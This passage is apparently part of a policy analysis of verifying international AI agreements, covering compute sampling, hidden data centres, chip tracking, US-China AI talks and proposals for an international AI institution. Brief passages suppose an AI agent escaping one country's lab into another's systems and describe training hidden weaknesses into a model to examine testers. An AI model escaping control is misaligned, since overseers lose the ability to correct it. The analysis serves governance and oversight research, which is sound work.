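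Verifiers could repeat just a sample of that work. Suppose each record in the register covers the same number of chip-hours. To disguise a run just over the ban within one month, the operator would have to falsify at least 9.6% of the records. A random sample of 30 records would then have a 95% chance of including a false one, by the same logic that nuclear inspectors apply to containers. If the run were spread over a year, the same chance would require a sample of about 380. Checking that many records is quite practical if repeating a job reliably exposes a false record, but Baker and colleagues include that among the unsolved research problems.

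The method stops being practical at the lower threshold. A run of 10²² FLOP would use about 0.1% of the site's capacity for a month, and honest operators probably lose track of more than that through failed jobs and maintenance. Verifiers would need to rely instead on restricted connections or devices that monitor the chips continuously.

The same arithmetic explains the 16-chip limit. At the same rate, 16 chips would need 18 days to reach the level at which monitoring begins, but almost five years to reach the level at which the ban applies.

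### How soon could it work?

The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that many AI agreements could become verifiable within a few years if governments and researchers prepare for them. One scheme in the report combines simple, single-purpose devices in each data centre with a shared data centre that both sides have checked. The shared site would analyse sensitive records without revealing them. Scher and Thiergart also argue that verification is probably feasible, even if governments need it very soon, because physical access can often replace technology that is not ready.

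Hidden data centres are the most serious problem for this optimistic view. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, puts the size of secret facility that states could detect at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, based on one analysis. The survey acknowledges that this analysis shows detection is possible at that scale but does not establish the smallest detectable site, and that active concealment has not been studied enough. The draft agreement would require detecting much smaller sites. At the rate in the example, a hidden site with 1,000 chips would exceed the ban in about a month, and the draft's limit for unmonitored chips is more than 600 times smaller than the facility in that analysis.

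Tracking chips from the factory would reduce the dependence on finding buildings, but many chips are already in use. Scher and colleagues insist on locating these chips, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored rather than on their share of the total. Suppose states own five million such chips and inspectors locate 99% of them. The remaining 50,000 could complete the 30-day run above in six days. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, which is an argument for starting the count early.

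Trade secrets are a more manageable obstacle, at least in theory. A developer's code, data and trained parameters may be worth billions, and the more a verifier sees, the more it can steal or leak. An article in Lawfare describes a possible cryptographic solution called privacy-preserving computation. The United States would run an agreed program on its private records and give China only the result and evidence that it had run the right program on the right data. China would do the same, so each side could check the other without learning its secrets.

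This would largely solve the secrecy problem for the records that a state submits, but it would not show that the state had submitted records for every chip it owns. Each side must also trust the computer that does the calculation, which is why many proposals depend on a shared data centre that nobody has built. The objection from secrecy may also extend beyond the data, because a government that lets foreign engineers install devices in its best data centres has to worry about what else those devices do.

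Falling compute needs would weaken an agreement even if every inspection succeeded. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement begins, it would take about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. In a little over four years it would take less than 10²², the level below which the draft requires no monitoring. A single discovery can also reduce compute needs as much as several ordinary improvements combined. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced them about sevenfold.

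The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to make the relevant advances, so states could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This is the weakest part of the plan, because a better algorithm may need only a few people and a modest computer, whereas a large training run needs a building, electricity and expensive chips. If AI agents take over much of the research, questioning the human experts will reveal even less. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which explores how states could check compliance with such rules, acknowledges that governments could turn the methods to harmful ends and that publishing them may help evaders.

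Most of the proposed verification equipment is untested. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the approaches they describe need years of research before they can be used, and Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until that research makes substantial progress. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more optimistic, suggesting that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control has managed. It recommends building an incomplete system first so that states can close its gaps quickly when they have the will.

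The Oxford timetable is believable for declared data centres in states that want the agreement to work, because verifiers know where to look and frequent visits can make up for poor instruments. It is much less believable for hidden sites, where progress depends on intelligence and a full count of the world's chips. Other obstacles may also take longer to overcome than the technical ones. *How to Catch a GPU* warns in its limitations section that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may stop verification before technical limits do. That survey does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

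### Prototypes and experience

The verification work of 2026 is more concrete than the earlier surveys, but it is still mainly designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips. The main advantage is that the two sides would not need a processor they both trust. The recordings would be raw evidence of what the chips did, and verifiers would still need separate methods to establish that the work was as declared and followed the rules.

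*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* combines several of these ideas. Network taps capture the evidence, and the operator must commit to the records before anyone chooses which to examine, which prevents the operator from altering them later. Verifiers then select records at random and study them on computers with no outside connection. They could use this design to distinguish training from ordinary use and to check that a data centre runs only approved models. The backup plan is to use zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. These would remove the need for isolated computers, but the technique is not yet mature enough.

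Developers are starting to turn some of these proposals into software and equipment. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, which develops verification tools, describes the claims its products might check. These include claims that the model a company runs internally is the one that passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo has an interest in promoting verification, but its main request is sensible. It wants governments and companies to tell tool developers which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

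No government has announced a trial of such equipment in a rival's data centre. The closest thing to practical use is likely to come from American export controls on chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines measures that could be in place in about a year. These would check whether chips stay in authorised places, whether their buyers and users are legitimate, and whether anyone uses them for prohibited purposes. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the exporters or accredited auditors could do the checking. Avellar and Grunewald note that the same mechanisms could later help monitor international agreements.

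That experience would be valuable, particularly for tracking chips, but it would come from a one-sided arrangement. The American government can attach conditions to a sale, while China has no similar leverage over data centres in Texas or Virginia. American export records may also cover a shrinking share of China's chips, because they omit those made and installed in China. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence, as China tries to develop its own.

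The parts of a future verification system have very different amounts of experience behind them:

| Part | Experience so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model's abilities | Three years of work by national institutes with willing developers | Proof that the tested model is the one in use |
| Site visits and interviews | Long use in nuclear inspections | A trial between rivals at an AI data centre |
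| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Long use in other fields | Any measure of how often they would reveal an AI violation |
| Sealed computing inside chips | Commercial use for data security | Resistance to a state that controls the building |
| Taps, sensors and shared data centres | Designs and early tools | Finished equipment that both sides accept |
| Finding hidden data centres | One analysis of large sites | Smaller sites and deliberate concealment |

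A small experiment could fill several of these gaps. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and organised attempts to defeat the proposed systems. An American and a Chinese team could install taps on a few hundred old chips running an open-weight model, then take turns hiding an undeclared job. Neither side would expose valuable secrets, and each would learn how often the other's cheating went unnoticed. Because nothing would be at stake, success would be only moderate evidence that the method would work against a government's most important project.

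### Talks between Washington and Beijing

When a journalist asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. China also has doubts. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting, a commentator at Tsinghua University in Beijing, treats Anthropic's cautious release of its Mythos model as a claim to the moral high ground that highlighted a deeper problem in American AI safety governance. The United States and China would each like evidence about the other, but so far they have agreed only to talk and to warn each other, not to carry out inspections.

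The current talks originated at the May 2026 summit between President Trump and President Xi in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts the planned government discussions on AI safety among the summit's most important results, but warns that rivalry over chips and military uses makes these discussions vulnerable to disputes about intent, access and verification.

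On 20 September, Bessent proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the governments had held their first AI dialogue during the latest round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trade talks are an awkward setting for discussing AI. Trade officials can arrange a meeting quickly, but they do not run intelligence agencies or data centres, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks.

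Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced an agreement to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official statements. The American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text calls it an AI dialogue and says "in November". These differences are trivial for a series of conversations, but treaty negotiators would have to agree on what the subject is called, and then on much harder definitions, such as what counts as a single training run.

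An incident channel could be very useful if an AI agent escaped from one country's laboratory into another's computer systems. But each government would decide what to report, so the channel, like an unchecked declaration, would depend on honesty. A government planning to break an agreement could join as easily as one that meant to keep it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Neither government has made clear in public whether the November round of talks took place.

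Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

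They did agree on one point. According to Bessent, both leaders accepted that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major operation should begin without one (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The principle is sensible, and it is the most specific understanding the two governments have reached, but it is unusually hard for outsiders to verify. An inspector can count chips in a data centre, but cannot see whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or simply approved it. The Oxford report singles out detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons as an area with severe political obstacles.

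A more limited approach would better suit the current relationship between the United States and China. The Carnegie Endowment recommends what it calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own safeguards and shares selected information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous abilities. Officials could discuss sensitive matters, and researchers outside government could discuss the rest. Neither country would have to open its data centres to inspection. The exchanges could also let American and Chinese engineers develop verification equipment together before their governments need it.

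Trump and Xi are due to meet once more in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The main unfinished business that American officials have mentioned is tariffs.

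## The 2026 call for an international institution, and whether one body should do all three jobs

While American and Chinese officials were discussing an alert channel, leaders of other countries asked for much more. On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal to keep the most advanced AI models under human control. Støre had explained the motive five days earlier in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), saying that the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products.

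The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is about a page long and creates no legal duties. But it puts heads of government on record as wanting to explore an institution with some role in verification. Neither the UN scientific panel nor the testing network has such a role.

### Who signed

*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. Two were from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The others included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers.

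A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Of the ten members of the testing network, only Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore were on the first list, so the two governments with the most testing experience were missing.

None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council was on that list either. Their absence would matter if an AI institution copied the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board refers breaches to the Council, where any permanent member can veto a penalty. Most of the signatories, including Iceland and Moldova, also gave up little by signing, because they have no frontier developers to open to inspection.

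### What the leaders asked for

The leaders made separate requests to companies, to governments and regional organisations, and to UN member states. Most concern standards and model testing.

| Request | Function | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies: transparent safety protocols | Standard-setting by the companies themselves | Who judges the protocols |
| Companies: mandatory testing before release, by qualified evaluators with sufficient access | Model testing | Who decides which evaluators are qualified and how much access is sufficient |
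| Governments: common standards | Standard-setting | Whether the standards bind anyone |
| Governments: shared reports of serious incidents | Declarations, useful to all three functions | Who checks that the reports are complete |
| Governments: access for every region to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation | Scientific assessment and model testing | Who pays, and whose evaluation counts as trusted |
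| UN members: an institution that could set standards | Standard-setting | How it relates to the standards that governments coordinate |
| UN members: the same institution could "enable verification" | Treaty verification | Who verifies, and against which rules |
| UN members: the same institution could convene states when models cross capability thresholds | Model testing, then diplomacy | Who measures the threshold, and what the states do next |

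The word "mandatory" appears in the request to companies, which can make testing compulsory only for their own staff. The request to governments covers standards, transparency and incident reports, but not a law requiring tests. Read literally, the testing clause would let a company comply by writing the tests into its own policy, which it could change a year later. The leaders probably meant a stronger requirement, but legislators would have to enact it.

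Shared incident reports would help scientific assessment most, by bringing together cases that no single company or country sees in full. They would help verification less, because a developer that reports nothing may have had no incidents, may have hidden them, or may not have noticed them, as happened at first with OpenAI in the Hugging Face case.

The threshold clause depends on timing. Suppose testers need a month to establish that a new closed model has crossed an agreed threshold for hacking ability, and governments need two more months to meet. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match closed ones at hacking, so governments would have one to four months to act before anyone could download a comparable model. Testing before release would give them no warning about a model that its developer never intended to release.

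### Who would verify?

A body that enables verification need not carry it out. Stanciuc paraphrased the clause as a request for a body that would "verify compliance", and some signatories may have understood it that way too. At least four arrangements would fit the wording:

- The institution employs its own inspectors, who visit data centres and report to the member states.
- States inspect one another, as American and Soviet teams did under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the institution supplies agreed methods and equipment.
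- National institutes check the companies on their own territory, and the institution checks the institutes.
- States publish declarations, the institution collects them, and each government judges them with its own intelligence.

These arrangements differ mainly in whom a state must admit. Chatham House, a London think tank, thinks enforceable agreements are politically untenable at present. It argues that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements when it could regulate at home. If that is right, the first arrangement would fail unless inspectors could work without seeing the weights, for example by counting chips or using sealed computers. Almost everyone could accept the fourth because it adds so little to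 what governments can already do.

The leaders also left open whose conduct the institution would help to verify. Checking that a company ran the safety tests it promised is much easier than checking that a government has no secret training project. The vague clause was easier for 22 leaders to sign, and it commits them only to "explore" an institution. But negotiators cannot estimate a budget or draft rules of access until they choose which kind of checking the institution would support.

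### New York, Paris and London

Two days after the launch, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). Common test standards and disclosure are in the easier half of the leaders' requests. Companies have their own reasons to want them, since meeting one agreed test costs less than meeting a different one in every market. The day before the briefing, President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

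Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, thought the week's proposals too slow. Aguirre wants every country to license AI companies immediately, hold them and their executives liable for serious harm, halt the most dangerous work, and bar companies that ignore basic safety requirements from its market. National governments could begin most of this without a new institution, which is an advantage. But the threat of losing a market has little force when a company keeps a model for its own use or builds it for its own country's military. The work Aguirre wants to halt includes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. This happens inside laboratories, so rivals would still need a way to check that it had stopped.

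The main follow-up came on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society organisations. All of these governments except France had also signed in September. France's addition was important because Mistral AI is French. Google and Meta were not on the published list, which remains open.

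The Paris signatories agreed to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and weapons. They gave the testing network a role in making results more comparable and easier for other countries to use. They also promised to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools, attack protocols and stress-test results. Teige (2026) adds in *Finland’s AI Safety Push* that participants pledged to share warnings about serious incidents.

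This is a fairly concrete programme for model testing, though its value depends on how much the signatories classify as sensitive. The British institute has so far withheld the names of the models behind many of its scores, and a repository with the same policy would have limited use for Kenya or Latvia.

The Paris declaration relies on national authorities for compliance. Companies are to follow rigorous safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation. This is clearer than "enable verification", but it is difficult to apply to Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI because the United States did not sign. Either an American agency would have to oversee commitments its government never made, or Canadian and French authorities would have to oversee companies whose laboratories are mostly abroad.

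Britain has taken a separate route. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the government wanted to broker a global AI agreement during its coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The six powers that Stanciuc listed as missing all belong to the G20, so it is a better place than the original appeal to seek their consent. But the G20 decides by consensus and has no permanent secretariat or inspectors, so it could announce an agreement but another body would have to check compliance. Britain also moved closer to the appeal's organisers on 12 November, when it agreed to deepen cooperation with Norway on AI, including security and international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

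The UN's AI initiatives would support some of the proposed functions better than others. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the UN's scientific panel, its annual dialogue on AI governance and a UNESCO method that governments use to assess their own readiness for AI. In July, Secretary-General António Guterres also announced a fund for AI and a network for building countries' capacity. These could help meet the request for wider access to scientific expertise. None of them tests frontier models or inspects anything, so an institution with those tasks would have to be built almost from scratch. Guterres is stepping down, and his successor could decide how much effort the UN puts into the idea.

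### Restraint between the United States and China

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Just Security, 2026), Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the two leading powers. The companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), proposes constraints that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited".

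Each of these terms implies a different job. Reporting produces declarations. Independent auditing is closest to model testing and to the work of evaluators inside companies. Verification between states also has to cover what a state has not declared. "Independent" needs a definition too, since an auditor with no ties to OpenAI may still be American, which would matter to the Chinese government.

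A simple game shows why hidden work matters most for their argument. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that each country gains 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gains 4, unless its rival detects the breach in time and races too, in which case it gains 1. If the chance of detection is p, a country that cheats gains 4 − 3p on average, so holding back is better only when p is above one third. If a hidden data centre has only a 20% chance of detection, cheating gains 3.4 on average, which is more than the 3 from holding back, however good the auditing of declared models.

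The chance of detection needed to make restraint the better choice falls if racing is dangerous for the winner too. If the payoff for racing alone drops from 4 to 3.2 because a country might lose control of its own system, the chance of detection only has to exceed about 9%. A credible scientific assessment can therefore support restraint by changing what leaders think they would gain by winning, while verification supports it by changing their chance of racing undetected. If leaders already believe that racing is very dangerous, even a poor inspection system might be enough to deter them.

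### Should assessment stay separate?

The United Nations University policy brief *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) argues that separating assessment from regulation protects scientific credibility and makes governments more likely to use the findings. Its main example is the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, which the General Assembly created in 1955. Experts from 31 member states evaluate sources of radiation and their health effects. The committee sets no standards and has no enforcement role, but the IAEA and others use its findings to write safety standards.

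The same reasoning applies to AI. If a panel's finding that a type of model was dangerous automatically sent inspectors to the companies that made it, the governments of the countries where those companies are based would fight over the panel's wording and nominate experts who would defend their interests. Governments have less reason to interfere when a separate body decides how to respond to a finding.

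The radiation committee has kept its authority for nearly seven decades, but nobody knows whether it would have done so with regulatory powers. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that the committee can be slow to evolve and depends on others to act on its work, and they want faster reporting for AI. The climate panel has no regulatory powers either, yet four governments blocked a text that would have welcomed one of its reports. Separating assessment from regulation probably reduces political pressure without removing it. The argument also covers only the boundary between those two functions, so it offers little guidance on whether testers and inspectors should work for the same organisation.

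### What a combined body could share

The best argument for combining the functions is that few people can do any of them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for American law, points out that a testing requirement is effective only to the extent that the testing body has the staff and tools to apply it. Britain took three years to recruit more than 100 technical staff. Three international bodies would compete for the same people, while a single body could move a specialist from a routine test to an urgent inspection. Separate bodies could get part of this benefit by lending each other staff.

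The argument about shared data is more difficult. Testers could tell inspectors which abilities to look for, and inspectors who count chips could tell a scientific panel how fast computing capacity is growing, which the panel now has to learn from companies and outside estimates. But a government that opens its records to inspectors will want a guarantee that their contents will stay out of public reports, and perhaps out of test laboratories staffed by its rivals. Departments could safely share totals, but not training code.

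A combined body would also avoid some delays. If one organisation measured a threshold, checked the result and called the meeting, agencies would not have to negotiate the transfer of confidential files. This might save weeks, though governments' decisions will usually take longer than the transfer.

The IAEA shows that one body can perform several functions. It inspects nuclear material, publishes safety standards and helps countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and energy. This help gives states without nuclear weapons something in return for admitting inspectors. An AI body could offer a similar exchange by evaluating models for countries that have no institute of their own.

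Even so, the IAEA leaves the assessment of radiation science to the UN committee and decisions on penalties to the Security Council. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, notes that separate treaties established the IAEA and other parts of the nuclear regime. Governments agreed the agency's statute in 1956, twelve years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. They could therefore create an AI institution with modest tasks now and give it inspection powers later. The draft's annotations advise against smaller steps that only preserve the option of a halt, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. That objection is strong if governments would agree to a treaty today. If they would not, an institution with trained staff would at least shorten the wait once they were willing.

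Ho and colleagues expect different obstacles for different institutions: politicisation for a body that builds scientific consensus, fast technical change for one that sets standards, and too little access to models for one that does safety research. A single organisation that combined every function from the start would face all of them, and a dispute over an inspection could stop its other work. As an invented example, suppose governments have a 90% chance of agreeing on joint assessment, 60% on joint testing and 20% on inspections. An all-or-nothing package would then have at most a 20% chance, even though governments would probably accept most of it. A good bargain might raise the chance of agreeing on inspections, but it would have to raise it a lot to justify delaying assessment and testing.

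### Certifying national institutes

A middle course would leave testing to national institutes and have an international body certify or audit them. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, similarly audits how well governments oversee aviation safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests national rules that could include risk assessments, approval before training, reports on how data centres use their chips, and checks before release. The proposed International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems.

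*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes giving the institutes more power. Its treaty would set a compute threshold above which developers face rigorous oversight, including audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable, which would turn a technical finding into an enforcement decision. Developers who now submit models willingly may be less forthcoming with a tester who can stop their project, so the network would need a legal right to access models from the start.

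Certification could begin with a practical examination. The international body would take an open-weight model, train twenty hidden weaknesses or abilities into it and ask each institute to find them. If the pass mark were 18, an institute that finds 90% of them on average would pass about 68% of the time, and one that finds 70% would pass about 4% of the time. A pass mark of 17 would raise those figures to 87% and 11%. Planting more of them would separate good institutes from poor ones more reliably. An examination like this might have caught the faulty settings in Japan's first test of GLM-5.3, and no company would have to reveal secrets for it.

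Even a highly competent institute could report what its government told it to, so auditors would have to repeat some tests on real models. If an institute had falsified 3 of its 30 reports in a year and auditors repeated the tests for 10 chosen at random, they would have a 72% chance of including at least one false report. They would need access to the original models, perhaps in a sealed facility inside the country, which raises again the objection that Chatham House attributes to China.

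Certification is therefore a promising way to organise model testing, but it would only partly solve verification. It would work for rules about declared models, such as a requirement to test for certain abilities before release. Verifying a limit on training compute would still require a search for chips and data centres missing from the institutes' records.

The case for leaving model testing to national institutes would be stronger if institutes from rival countries got similar results when testing for the same deliberately planted weaknesses, or if one published a damaging finding about a leading company at home and kept its budget. The most useful evidence would be a government accepting a foreign institute's result without repeating the test. The case for international testers would be stronger if institutes that had agreed on methods still consistently judged domestic models more leniently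 than foreign testers did. The US government's request in September that new models go to American agencies before British ones is an early sign that even close allies may insist on their own tests.
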